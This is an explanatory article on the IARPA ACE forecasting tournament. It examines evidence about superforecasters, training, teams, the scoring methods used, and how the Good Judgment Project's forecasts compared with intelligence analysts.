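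Seer adds that using real money would have been easy, since participants received $250 anyway. That overlooks IARPA's ban on cash prizes for accuracy.

The poll forecasters were not paid for accuracy either, so the market's use of play money did not give the polls an unfair advantage in incentives. The experiments are a fair test of markets and polls when both reward accuracy only with status, which is a realistic choice for an agency that can't let its employees bet money on events such as coups. They don't show whether the same polls would beat a large real-money market.

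### Volunteers who chose their own questions

Random assignment makes the groups similar to each other but doesn't make them representative of people outside the experiment. To enter the first two seasons, people needed at least a bachelor's degree and had to complete about two hours of psychological and political tests. The participants were 83% male, with an average age of 36. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 of the project's forecasters and found them above average in intelligence and political knowledge.

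Chang and colleagues tested whether the benefit of training depended on cognitive ability. In the first season, they found some sign that the scenario course helped higher-ability forecasters less, possibly because they had less room to improve, but they found no such pattern in later seasons. This suggests that the benefit doesn't depend much on ability, at least within a group where nearly everyone has a degree. It is hard to know whether training would help people outside this group more or less. People who struggle with probabilities have more to learn, but they may find the course harder to apply.

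Intelligence analysts have similar education to these volunteers, but the volunteers signed up because they wanted to forecast and could leave whenever they liked. Analysts who have to take a course and join a team may put in less effort, and team members with careers to protect may find it harder to criticize a senior colleague's forecast.

The volunteers also chose which questions to answer. Chang and colleagues, like Mellers and colleagues, standardized scores within each question, which removes the advantage of picking easy questions but not of picking questions on familiar subjects. Someone who follows Russian politics and answers only questions about it can beat the average on those questions without being a better forecaster overall.

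This could have inflated the effects of both training and teamwork. Team members attempted fewer questions than people working alone, and in the first season trained people attempted fewer than untrained people. In the third season, the course told forecasters to look for questions where they had an advantage. Following that advice would improve a volunteer's score without improving any particular forecast, and an analyst whose boss assigns the questions can't follow it.

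## Superforecasters followed over several years

The Good Judgment Project assigned forecasters to training and teams at random, but it chose the members of its elite teams by their first-season scores. It took the top five forecasters from each experimental group, 60 in all, and put them in five teams of 12. Mellers and colleagues call this grouping by ability *tracking*. The idea comes from research on schools, where tracking can help the strongest students learn faster.

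The members of these elite teams were the first superforecasters. Rieber, the IARPA program manager, says in Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’* that he hadn't expected the program to find such people and doesn't think anyone else had.

### The first 60

The 60 superforecasters were 2.7% of the first season's 2,246 participants, so the usual description of them as the "top 2%" is a little loose. They also weren't exactly the 60 best, because they were the top five from each group. The sixth-best member of a group with both training and teammates may well have been a better forecaster than the fifth-best member of a group with neither.

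Their scores in the second season were much better than anyone else's (lower is better):

| Second-season group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Trained, in regular teams | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

A forecaster who always gave the eventual outcome a probability of about 63% would score 0.28, and one who always gave it about 69% would score 0.19. Superforecasters also did better in the first week of a question than trained regular teams did in the middle weeks, when more news was available.

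Kokotajlo cites a similar comparison from *Superforecasting*, the 2015 book by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner. Over all four seasons, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead. That comparison must use a minority of the questions, since questions in the first two seasons stayed open for only 102 days on average.

The superforecasters were better calibrated than trained people in regular teams, but still somewhat overconfident. Mellers and colleagues attribute much of the superforecasters' accuracy to better resolution, which is the ability to tell events that would happen from events that wouldn't. The best individual that season, Doug Lorch, scored 0.14. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who always says 93% would score about 0.13.

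### Why top scorers should slip back

The top scorers in a contest usually include some lucky people along with the skilled ones. Luck doesn't carry over to the next contest, so the winners' scores tend to fall back toward the average, an effect called regression to the mean. If luck had decided everything in the first season, the 60 superforecasters would have scored about average in the second.

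Kokotajlo, citing Tetlock and Gardner's book, gives the year-to-year correlation in scores as 0.65 for all forecasters. If scores follow a bell curve, the top 2% are on average 2.4 standard deviations better than the mean. With that correlation, their lead should fall to about 1.6 standard deviations the following year, which is still ahead of roughly 94% of forecasters.

Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters' accuracy did not decline in the second season, and concluded that political forecasting is at least partly a skill. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports the same result for two years in a row.

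The book gives a less dramatic account, describing some regression to the mean, with about 70% of superforecasters keeping their status from one year to the next. The two accounts are compatible because a group's average can hold steady while some members drop out of the top ranks and others improve.

But 70% is surprisingly high. On the same bell-curve assumption, a correlation of 0.65 would leave only about 27% of the top 2% in one year still in the top 2% the next. Keeping 70% would take a correlation of about 0.95.

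Part of the gap may come from how the project defined keeping one's status, or from scores that don't follow a bell curve. Superforecasters also answered more questions than other people, so luck affected their averages less. The remaining explanation is that joining an elite team made people better forecasters, which would help them keep their rank even if some had been lucky to get in.

*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also finds that accuracy persists. Forecasters' scores in each ACE season correlated with their scores in the next at 0.72, 0.68 and 0.71.

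These numbers probably overstate how stable skill is, for two reasons. Karvetski and colleagues multiplied each person's accuracy by the share of questions they answered, so the correlation partly reflects how consistent people's diligence was from one season to the next. The project also left some people in the same experimental condition for both seasons. Those who had probability training and helpful teammates in the first season kept both in the second, which raises the correlation even without any difference in talent.

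Even so, luck can't fully explain the results. Most of the forecasters included in these correlations never joined an elite team, and a contest of pure luck would produce a correlation of about zero. Forecasters who did well on one region or type of question also tended to do well on others, which suggests a general ability rather than luck in a few specialties.

### The prediction tournament paradox

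*A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) shows how a contest can measure skill fairly well and still do a poor job of identifying the best people.

Suppose a tournament has 100 questions, and the true probability of every event is 50%. A perfect forecaster says 50% each time and scores exactly 0.50 on ACE's scale. A worse forecaster says 40% or 60% at random. That person's score averages 0.52, but luck typically moves it by about 0.02 either way, so the worse forecaster beats the perfect one about 15% of the time. If a hundred people forecast this way, around 15 should finish ahead of the perfect forecaster.

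This happens because the Brier score squares errors, so small errors worsen it very little. They can also improve it, because when an event with a true probability of 50% happens, a forecast of 60% scores better than a forecast of 50%.

Aldous then simulated a more realistic tournament with 100 questions, whose true probabilities ranged from 5% to 95%, and 300 contestants, whose typical errors ranged evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the most accurate contestants never won. They all gave nearly the same forecasts, so they got nearly the same score. Among the many slightly less accurate contestants, whose forecasts varied more, a few always got lucky.

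Comparing two people is much more reliable. In Aldous's model, a contestant with a typical error of 10 points beats one with a typical error of 15 points 78% of the time. The problem arises with hundreds of contestants, because it becomes more likely that someone will get an outstanding score by luck.

The paradox depends on some contestants being almost perfect. When Aldous gave everyone larger errors, from 15 to 45 points, the more accurate contestants won more often, though still less often than one might expect. It is hard to say which version is closer to ACE, because nobody knows the true probability of an event such as a coup.

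Aldous points out that his model has a more serious weakness: it treats contestants' errors as independent. Real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, so fewer of them might land close to the truth by luck.

A high year-to-year correlation doesn't rule out the paradox. If the contestants in Aldous's first simulation played a second tournament, their two sets of scores would correlate at roughly 0.7 (an estimate from his assumptions, not a figure he gives), about the same as for ACE's forecasters. Most of this correlation comes from the large gap between good and bad forecasters, and it is weak evidence of the order of the people at the top.

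The Good Judgment Project took the top five forecasters from each group of about 200, so its rankings didn't have to be as accurate as those of a contest with one prize. A group chosen this way will be well above average even if it misses some of the best people. But Aldous found a similar pattern when he looked at the top ten finishers instead of just the winner. He notes that if luck played a large part in choosing superforecasters, their later success would be better evidence for the project's training methods, since something other than talent would have to explain it.

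### Talent, teammates and effort came together

The 60 superforecasters gained several advantages at once: excellent teammates, a flattering title and a reputation to protect. They also worked much harder than other forecasters. In the second season they answered an average of 95 questions and made 7.8 forecasts on each, or around 740 forecasts per person. Members of regular teams answered an average of 61 questions and made 1.6 forecasts on each, or about 100 per person.

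Members of the elite teams were also more likely than other forecasters to share news and ask their teammates questions, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*. In a 2015 article, Mellers and colleagues attributed superforecasters' success to ability and thinking style, skills specific to forecasting, motivation, and a better environment. They concluded that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created".

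That explanation seems right, but the project's design can't show how much each part contributed. A proper test would have randomly assigned half of the best 120 people from the first season to elite teams, then compared them with the other half, who would not have received the special treatment. An easier check would compare people who barely made the cut with people who barely missed it, since the two groups should have been almost equally skilled.

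Constant updating can't be the main reason for the superforecasters' lead, because they were already well ahead before there was much to update. The gap between them and trained regular teams was 0.15 in a question's first week and 0.09 in both later periods, whereas frequent updating should matter most late in a question's life, when other people's forecasts are out of date. Talent could explain the lead, and so could spending more time on the first forecast or having better teammates to discuss it with.

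Among trained people in the second season, working in a regular team instead of alone improved scores in the middle weeks by 0.08. Superforecasters, who worked in elite teams, did better than those regular teams by a further 0.09. If selection contributed nothing to that gap, moving from a regular team to an elite one would have helped slightly more than moving from working alone to a regular team. This is conceivable, since superforecasters made five times as many forecasts per question, but talent probably accounts for some of the difference.

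Warren Hatch was working on Wall Street when he joined the project as a volunteer. Some of his better teammates disappeared, and he later learned that the project had moved them to elite teams. Popular Science reports that he began copying their habits, explaining his forecasts in comments and revising them as news came in, and that after a couple of months "it clicked". The project invited him to become a superforecaster in the second year. His story can't show that the habits caused the improvement, because journalists are less likely to interview volunteers who copied the same habits and didn't improve.

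### Which traits and habits predict accuracy

Building a track record takes many resolved questions, so organizations would like to find good forecasters sooner. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, describe the better forecasters as more intelligent, more knowledgeable about politics and more willing to consider evidence against their own views. These forecasters also enjoyed puzzles and were competitive.

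Kokotajlo reports a correlation of 0.64 between accuracy and the predictions of a model that combines such traits with training, teamwork and behavior during the tournament, so the model accounts for about 41% of the variance in accuracy. But it can't be used to choose forecasters in advance, because it includes behavior such as how often they updated their forecasts.

Tests taken beforehand are much weaker predictors of accuracy. IARPA's follow-up tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition of 2018 and 2019, combined human judgment with statistical models. One of its research teams, SAGE, gave its volunteers tests of reasoning, thinking style and political knowledge. The results, together with age, gender and education, explained 14% of the differences in accuracy among 326 active forecasters.

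Track records became more informative than the tests after 20 questions had resolved. When records from 80 questions were added, SAGE's models explained 34% to 57% of the differences in accuracy on later questions. The best model gave more weight to questions that separated good forecasters from bad ones and accounted for how far ahead each forecast was made. Before 40 questions had resolved, though, the number of forecasts people had made predicted their later accuracy better than their scores did.

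Intelligence probably matters more in the general population than these studies suggest. Nearly all of ACE's volunteers had degrees and did well on the tests, and a trait can't explain much about a group whose members are similar in it. (Height would look unimportant in basketball if researchers studied only professional players.)

Tetlock and Gardner claim that "perpetual beta", a commitment to updating one's beliefs and improving oneself, predicts who becomes a superforecaster about three times as well as intelligence does. Kokotajlo looked for the data behind this claim and found neither the data nor a definition that would let anyone measure the trait.

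Karvetski and colleagues compared several predictors using 990 season-long records of ACE forecasters:

| Predictor | Average correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy in the previous season | 0.70 |
| Smaller updates | 0.57 |
| Quality of written explanations, as scored by a language model | 0.55 |
| More forecasts per question | 0.52 |
| Longer explanations | 0.30 |

Forecasters who made smaller updates tended to be more accurate, as did those who updated more often. This suggests that good forecasters adjust gradually as evidence arrives, for example from 30% to 26% to 21%, while others leave a forecast alone for weeks and then change it by a large amount.

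But small updates may be a result of accuracy rather than a cause. If an event never happens, a forecaster who started at 15% needs to move only 15 points, while one who started at 70% needs to move 70. Telling the second forecaster to make smaller updates would keep a bad forecast in place for longer.

The season-long accuracy measure also counts participation, so it favors the habits of active forecasters. Karvetski and colleagues also measured how well individual forecasts did against the crowd, and every predictor of this was weak. Past accuracy and update size each had a correlation of 0.13 with it. A single outcome depends too much on chance for any trait or habit to predict one forecast's score very well.

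### Does it matter whether a forecast is 20% or 23%?

Good forecasters also use more precise numbers. Friedman and colleagues tested whether this precision is meaningful by rounding people's forecasts and scoring them again. If the difference between 20% and 23% is meaningless, rounding shouldn't make the scores worse.

Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues used more than 750,000 forecasts by over 1,700 people from the last three seasons. They report the results of rounding these forecasts to seven categories, the number that US intelligence agencies use for phrases such as "unlikely" and "almost certainly". The scores below have been converted from their original scale to ACE's.

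| Group | Original score | Increase in error, seven unequal categories | Increase in error, seven equal categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.378 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Trained, in teams | 0.272 | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.186 | 6.1% | 10.4% |

The agencies' scale has unequal categories, with narrower ones near 0% and 100%. Rounding forecasts to it made almost no difference for ordinary forecasters. For superforecasters, it raised the average score from 0.186 to about 0.197, a small loss of accuracy that an agency could avoid just by letting its analysts write down a number.

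Equal categories reduce accuracy more because they are too wide at the ends of the scale. The lowest one runs from 0% to about 14%, so a forecast of 1% becomes 7%. If the event doesn't happen, the score worsens from 0.0002 to about 0.01. People who are often confident and right lose a little accuracy each time. The researchers report that the benefit of precision doesn't depend on such extreme forecasts, but the large difference between the two columns suggests that the ends of the scale matter a good deal.

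Rounding superforecasters' forecasts to the nearest 10 percentage points made the forecasts significantly less accurate. Kokotajlo first wrote that rounding to the nearest 5 points did so as well, then added a note that this may be wrong. Some readers concluded that superforecasters can distinguish between probabilities one percentage point apart, but this evidence doesn't show that.

Precision was correlated with accuracy, training, experience and frequent updating, but not with education, numeracy or intelligence. The researchers conclude that people can learn to be more precise. Telling a poor forecaster to say 23% instead of 20% probably wouldn't help, though, because the extra digit is useful only if it reflects some knowledge.

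### What 55,000 explanations reveal

ACE's forecasters could also write a rationale for each probability, and the Good Judgment Project's volunteers wrote 424,764. Karvetski and colleagues analyzed 55,463 of them, keeping only each person's first rationale on a yes-or-no question and dropping those under ten words. Half of these were 35 words or shorter.

The researchers described 60 patterns of reasoning and predicted whether each would go with better or worse forecasts. The patterns included looking at how often similar events had happened before and reducing a complicated situation to a single cause. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, then rated every rationale from 0 to 2 on each pattern, at a total cost of about $400.

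Causal reasoning appeared in 77% of rationales, but statistical reasoning in only 19%. Forecasts tended to be worse when the rationale showed extreme confidence, oversimplified the problem, relied on gut feeling or considered evidence for only one side. They tended to be better when the rationale was concrete and factual and supported the probability. Of the 36 patterns clearly linked to a forecaster's overall accuracy, 34 went in the predicted direction.

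The researchers then combined the ratings into a single score for each rationale. The score's correlation with the accuracy of a single forecast was only 0.19, but a forecaster's average score over a season had a correlation of 0.51 with their accuracy. For older methods of text analysis, which mostly count types of words, the correlations were 0.06 and 0.39.

The score was more useful for identifying weak forecasters than superforecasters, because accuracy rose steeply from the worst explanations to the poor ones, then much more slowly. A manager could use such scores to decide which forecasts to review, but they would be a poor way to choose an elite team.

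The ACE questions resolved years before GPT-4o was trained, so its training data may have included many of the outcomes. The researchers applied the same scoring to a separate set of forecasts made after the model's training data ended. The correlations were 0.16 for single forecasts and 0.46 for forecasters, only slightly lower than before, so exposure to the outcomes can't explain most of the result.

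They also compared the model's scores with human ratings. In ACE's last season, forecasters had rated thousands of each other's rationales for usefulness. Among rationales with enough ratings, the human ratings correlated with the accuracy of single forecasts at 0.07, compared with 0.23 for the model's scores. For forecasters' overall accuracy, the correlations were 0.40 for the human ratings and 0.50 for the model's scores. The human raters strongly favored long explanations, although length was almost unrelated to a forecast's accuracy.

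This comparison wasn't entirely fair to the humans. They had only the explanation, while the model also had the probability, so the two could be compared. Whether they matched was one of the strongest signs of accuracy. The researchers had also used ACE's results to weight each of the model's ratings, but did nothing similar for the human ratings.

### Bias, information and noise

Training, teamwork and tracking could each improve forecasts by reducing bias, reducing noise or adding information. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) proposed a statistical model, BIN, to work out which of these improvements each had made.

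Suppose that half the events in a tournament have an 80% chance of happening, that the other half have a 20% chance, and that the best possible forecaster can tell which are which.

- A forecaster with a *bias* makes the same kind of error every time, such as saying 90% and 30%. Being 10 points too high on every question adds 0.02 to the expected score.
- A forecaster with *noise* is 10 points too high on some questions and 10 points too low on others, for no good reason. This also adds 0.02.
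- A forecaster without *information* can't tell the two kinds of event apart and says 50% every time, which adds 0.18.

The BIN model estimates bias, information and noise from a large set of forecasts and outcomes. It classifies variation in the forecasts as information if it correlates with the outcomes and as noise if it doesn't. A consistent lean toward yes or no is bias. Noise can therefore come from carefully studying a factor that turns out to be irrelevant, as well as from careless guessing.

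The project's researchers had designed training, teams and tracking mainly to reduce bias, according to Commoncog, a blog about business and decision-making. But *Bias, Information, Noise* finds that reducing noise played a surprisingly consistent role in all three. Mellers and Satopää told Knowledge at Wharton that noise mattered much more than they had expected.

*Forecasting Accuracy*, on the blog Entropic Thoughts, summarizes the paper as showing that most known ways to improve forecasts work mainly by reducing noise. Training reduced noise a little, and teamwork reduced it a lot. Teams also had better information on short-range forecasts and less bias on long-range ones. Superforecasters improved in much the same ways as regular teams. Like the project's other results, this one mixes the effects of selection and treatment. The elite teams may have had less noise because the project picked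 steadier people, or because good teammates caught their mistakes.

In later work, Satopää and colleagues found that simple averaging also helps almost entirely by reducing noise. This may be why training improved individual forecasts in the project's fourth season but not the average forecast. In the example above, averaging a hundred noisy forecasters removes nearly all of the 0.02 penalty, while averaging a hundred forecasters with the same bias leaves it unchanged.

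### Looking for superforecasters elsewhere

Konstantinos Nikolopoulos, of Durham University Business School, told Popular Science that he accepted that superforecasting was accurate. His main objection was that searching through thousands of volunteers over several years is too slow and expensive for most organizations. In a 2021 study, Katsagounos, Nikolopoulos and colleagues tried a smaller search of 314 people over nine months and identified two superforecasters.

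The result is encouraging but gives little support to Nikolopoulos's broad claim that any organization could do the same with its own staff. If a superforecaster is simply someone in the top 2%, any group of 314 people contains six by definition, even if they are all guessing. A stricter standard avoids that problem, but two people are too few to rule out luck. A convincing test would check whether the same two did well again on new questions.

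The Hybrid Forecasting Competition provides better evidence that forecasting skill exists outside ACE's unusual pool of volunteers. In its second season, the SAGE team recruited 547 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Only 11% had a bachelor's degree, and most of those who took a politics quiz were overconfident about their answers. The recruits' accuracy still persisted over time, and models that included their records on the first 200 questions explained 41% to 53% of the differences in accuracy on later questions.

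An organization could probably find its better forecasters by scoring everyone on a few dozen questions, but it shouldn't expect them to match the Good Judgment Project's superforecasters. The best of 300 employees will usually be less exceptional than the best of several thousand enthusiasts, and few employees will have time to make 700 forecasts a year.

### From research label to trademark

The Good Judgment Project's team turned its work into a company, Good Judgment Inc., and "Superforecaster" is now a trademark. The company sells consulting, training workshops and access to its forecasters. Its chief scientist, Eva Chen, had worked for one of the losing ACE teams before joining the Good Judgment Project.

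Clients rarely bring a question that can be scored, so the company helps them write several specific questions with deadlines, whose answers together inform the original question. Hatch told Popular Science that the forecasts add little when good public probabilities already exist, as with oil prices, or when little public information is available, as with decisions based on classified data.

The company finds new talent through Good Judgment Open, a public website where anyone can make forecasts. It also offers Staffcasting, a program for finding good forecasters among a client's employees.

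As a result, "superforecaster" now has two meanings. In the ACE research, it meant someone who had finished near the top of a particular season, on questions that IARPA chose. Today it can also mean someone whom Good Judgment Inc. has approved, perhaps after years of good forecasts on other questions against other competitors. Such a person may be as good as the original 60 or better, but the scores from 2012 and 2013 aren't evidence of that. The company also has a commercial interest in the idea that forecasting talent is rare and lasts, so its claims about its forecasters deserve the same scrutiny as any other company's claims about its product.

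## Comparisons with intelligence analysts and later trials in government

The Good Judgment Project beat professional intelligence analysts, who had access to classified information, by a wide margin in a comparison of their forecasts. This result is the source of the best-known claim about superforecasters, that they beat the analysts by about 30%. But the comparison did not test superforecasters separately, and much of the gap may come from how the project combined its forecasts.

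### Where the 30% came from

Citing a participant in the project, the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius wrote on November 1, 2013, that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for analysts who could read intercepts and other secret data. The following April, The Washington Times (2014), relaying an NPR story, attributed the 30% advantage to the top 1% of forecasters.

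Tetlock has given a different version, quoted by Kokotajlo, in which the Good Judgment Project beat a prediction market inside the intelligence community by "25 or 30 percent". This compares the whole project, not just its superforecasters, with a market's prices rather than with the average analyst. But Mellers and colleagues wrote in a 2017 article that superforecasters had outperformed US intelligence analysts by roughly 30%. Luckbox repeats this claim and quotes Mellers calling it "the good news and the bad news".

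The 2017 article cites an unpublished study by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA program manager, and colleagues. According to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment Inc., its main result was that the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the analysts' market over 139 questions.

Ignatius can't have relied on the finished study. Its questions ran from the fall of 2013 to the early summer of 2014, and fewer than 28 had closed when his column appeared. Christian Ruhl, who co-wrote a white paper on government forecasting, says someone leaked early results to Ignatius. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler suggest he may have seen data from the previous season, but say they don't know. The well-known 30% figure and the study's 34.7% may therefore come from different data.

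### What Goldstein and colleagues compared

IARPA and an office of the Director of National Intelligence opened the Intelligence Community Prediction Market on a classified network in 2010. DARPA had canceled an earlier government prediction market, the Policy Analysis Market, a day after announcing it. The new market used points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that about 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts on it.

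Goldstein and colleagues compared this market with one of the project's algorithms, "All Surveys Logit". The algorithm weighted and extremized recent poll forecasts in the project's usual way, using forecasters' psychological test results, track records and expertise. The pool included thousands of regular forecasters and a few dozen superforecasters. Lower scores are better, and the algorithm scored 0.15 to the market's 0.23.

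The researchers chose this algorithm because it was the most accurate of about 20 they compared. Choosing the best method after seeing the results usually overstates its accuracy, but several of the project's other methods were within 2% of it, so this bias can explain very little of the 35% gap.

A less obvious problem is the way ACE averaged scores over days. The Brier score rewards honesty on a single forecast, but the daily average can reward exaggeration on questions that close early if the event happens. Suppose a question lasts at most two days. A forecaster thinks the event has a 20% chance of happening on the first night, which would close the question, and no chance after that.

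- If the event happens, today's forecast is the whole score.
- If it doesn't, today's forecast is only half of the score, because tomorrow's counts too.

Today's forecast therefore matters twice as much if the event happens. A forecaster who believes the chance is 20% adds 0.288 to their expected score by reporting 20%, but only 0.267 by reporting 33%, and a lower score is better. The project ranked its poll forecasters by this rule, which gave them a reason to adapt to it that the analysts, who earned points by trading, didn't have. Nobody has measured the effect, but probably few volunteers worked out the trick, and it can't help on questions that stay open for a fixed time.

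### Better people or a better method?

Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, of the research consultancy Arb, looked for every study that compared skilled forecasters with experts. In their review, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (Leech and Yagudin, 2022), they note that Goldstein's study also included results for the project's own prediction market and for a plain average of its forecasters' predictions.

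| How the project combined its volunteers' forecasts | Result against the analysts' market |
|---|---|
| Best algorithm | About 35% better |
| Prediction market | About the same |
| Plain average | Notably worse |

The volunteers' advantage disappears when they use the same method as the analysts. This fits the results of the project's randomized experiment, in which polls combined by an algorithm beat markets, and markets beat plain averages. Leech and Yagudin are 85% confident that the method explains part of the gap. Yagudin suspects that the same algorithm would have dramatically improved the analysts' forecasts too.

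This seems the best reading of the evidence, but nobody ran the experiment needed to test it. Researchers would have had to ask the analysts for probabilities and combine them in the same way as the volunteers'. The analysts might have gained less from this than the volunteers did. As the coin example showed, extremizing works best when people hold different pieces of the evidence, and analysts who read the same classified reports may share most of theirs.

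Even a tie between the two markets is surprising, since the analysts could read everything the volunteers could and secret reports as well. Ruhl offers several possible reasons in his comments on the review:

- Analysts specialize, but the market covered everything, so an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been betting on the price of the ruble.
- Some may have treated the market as a game or a break from work.
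- People tend to trust secret information more than public information of the same quality, so access to secrets could have misled them.
- A classified market can have only a limited number of traders, which makes its prices less reliable.

Thin trading is probably a smaller problem than it sounds, because both markets used an automated market maker, which did better than an ordinary exchange in *Crowd Prediction Systems*. But a market maker doesn't make up for the missing knowledge of analysts who never log in.

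### The company's reply

Leech and Yagudin originally wrote that Goldstein's study had tested superforecasters. A commenter pointed out that it hadn't, and after some discussion they decided to make the wording more precise. Good Judgment Inc. confirmed a few days later that the study had no group made up only of superforecasters. The company also revised what Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler call "imprecise language" on its website. It now says it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst.

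The two company authors offer an indirect comparison. In ACE's fourth season, the project ran a prediction market for superforecasters only. The project's chief data scientist found no statistically significant difference between that market and All Surveys Logit on the same questions. All Surveys Logit had beaten the analysts' market by 34.7% a year earlier, so a superforecaster market would presumably have beaten the analysts' market too.

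This is a good argument against giving the algorithm all the credit. If superforecasters can match the algorithm while using a market, choosing the right people can make up for a weaker method. But the argument combines results from two seasons with different questions, and failing to find a significant difference doesn't prove that two methods are equally good.

The comparison is also between the best few percent of the volunteers and whichever analysts chose to trade. A fairer comparison would be with a market of the analysts with the best records, which the agencies had the data to create. Outsiders can't recalculate the original result, because the project's successors don't know which 139 of that season's 161 questions appeared on the classified market.

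### Forecasts in intelligence reports

Most analysts write reports rather than trade on a market, so a 2018 study compared the classified market with 41 reports from 2012 to 2014. The researchers turned statements in the reports into 99 questions and posted them on the market. Since the reports rarely gave probabilities, five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probability each report implied. The market's probabilities were, on average, 11 percentage points closer to what happened than these estimates.

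Mandel (2019) reanalyzed the data in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*. The readers had also given their own forecasts before opening each report and again after reading it. The scores below are doubled to match ACE's scale, on which a 50% forecast scores 0.50.

| Source of the forecast | Average score |
|---|---|
| The market | 0.38 |
| Readers' own forecasts before reading | 0.39 |
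| Readers' interpretation of the report | 0.50 |
| The same, allowing for later news | 0.48 |
| Readers' own forecasts after reading | 0.30 |

The forecasts that readers inferred from the reports were no more accurate than saying 50% every time. But the same readers' own forecasts, made individually, were about as accurate as the market's. After they read the reports, their own forecasts seemed more accurate than the market's, though the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

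Mandel doubts that the readers could set their own opinions aside when interpreting a report. Their own probabilities had a correlation of 0.52 with the ones they inferred from the reports. Readers whose own forecasts were more accurate also inferred more accurate forecasts from the reports, with a correlation of 0.98 across the five readers. Mandel concludes that the study really compared the market with five analysts who weren't trading on it.

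The 0.98 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because there were only five readers and they didn't all read the same reports. A reader who happened to get the hardest reports would score badly on both measures even without confusing the two tasks. Some correlation is also natural if the readers knew something about the future and the reports contained information about it.

The readers could insert their own views only because the reports were vague. On 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, their interpretations of the same report differed by 50 percentage points or more. Policymakers would have had the same trouble interpreting those reports. The study is therefore better evidence that the reports communicated probabilities poorly than that the analysts were poor forecasters.

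Mandel adds that a market could beat reports for reasons unrelated to the wisdom of crowds. Traders choose their topics and when to update, and they learn afterwards whether they were right, while report writers are usually assigned topics and deadlines. He proposes giving the same questions to the market and to analysts working in the usual way, with some analysts expressing their forecasts in words and others in numbers.

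### How well calibrated analysts are

Some analysts do attach numbers to their forecasts. In 2014 Mandel and Alan Barnes published an analysis of 1,514 such forecasts from Canadian strategic intelligence reports. They found that the analysts were very well calibrated and had a strong ability to separate events that happened from events that didn't. Senior analysts were better at separating the two than junior ones.

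The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they called likely happened more often than the probabilities they gave, and they were more underconfident on forecasts that mattered more for policy. Mandel thinks pressure to account for mistakes may explain this, since a cautious forecast is easier to defend.

The calibration term of the score (the average squared gap between stated probabilities and how often events happened) was 0.016 for the Canadian forecasts. In the study of 99 questions, it was 0.047 for the US market and 0.097 for the reports. The square roots give typical gaps of roughly 13, 22 and 31 percentage points. The probabilities from both the US market and the reports were too high. For example, only 4 of the 15 events that the market put at around 70% happened.

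These numbers don't show that Canadian analysts are better than American ones, or that they could match superforecasters. IARPA chose ACE's questions so that a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%, while the Canadian analysts forecast whatever their reports required, which could include events that were nearly certain. Mandel and Barnes found better calibration on easier questions. A fair comparison with superforecasters would require both groups to answer the same questions.

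The Canadian results suggest that agencies shouldn't copy ACE's training without first checking their own analysts' errors. The Good Judgment Project's volunteers were overconfident, so warning them about it made sense. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, by Mandel and Tetlock, argues that intelligence training already warns against overconfidence and almost ignores underconfidence. Telling underconfident analysts to be humbler will only make their reports less informative. The article also criticizes the training for focusing on biases and neglecting noise, the random errors whose reduction accounted for much of the improvement in ACE.

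### Superforecasters and subject experts

The classified market is a poor test of expertise because its traders often forecast outside their own fields. Better tests are scarce. Leech and Yagudin found surprisingly few studies comparing experts with skilled generalists. In several of these studies, the experts had goals other than accuracy or there were too few of them to form a good crowd. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* also describes much of the research on forecasting methods as immature.

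The best study in Leech and Yagudin's review found that forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. An unpublished extension of a study on disease forecasts compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, using similar methods to combine each group's answers. The forecasters were ahead by about 3%, too small a lead to support a general rule.

Warren Hatch, of Good Judgment Inc., objected that most of the studies in the review didn't include superforecasters. He is right, and this limits what the review can show about them. It also means there is little direct evidence for the popular claim that superforecasters beat experts. Hatch himself recommends combining the two groups.

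The pandemic produced more indirect evidence. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* studied ordinary members of the public and warns against concluding that experts would beat nonexperts who practice forecasting. It cites forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, who appear to have outperformed infectious disease modelers on several COVID-19 questions.

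Tetlock's earlier research doesn't settle the matter either. Leech checked *Expert Political Judgment* and found that the "dilettantes" whom readers often remember as matching experts also had PhDs, in other areas. Undergraduates did far worse than either group. This suggests that some general knowledge of politics is necessary, even if specializing further adds little.

Leech and Yagudin, two experienced forecasters, guess that there is a 40% chance that experts have a larger advantage in technical fields like machine learning, where even understanding the question takes training. They also guess that there is a one in three chance that an expert with basic forecasting training and regular practice could match the best forecasters. A useful experiment would test this by training specialists instead of replacing them.

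### Did the methods reach working analysts?

ACE originally planned to test its methods on working analysts in the fourth year. If IARPA carried out the test, the result is not public. Luckbox says that the Good Judgment Project competed against intelligence analysts during its last two years, but this appears to refer to the classified market. Competing against analysts also doesn't test whether they improve when given the project's tools.

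Samotin and colleagues report that the agencies circulated the project's training course to analysts, but nobody they interviewed knew of any attempt to include forecasts from prediction polls in a finished intelligence report.

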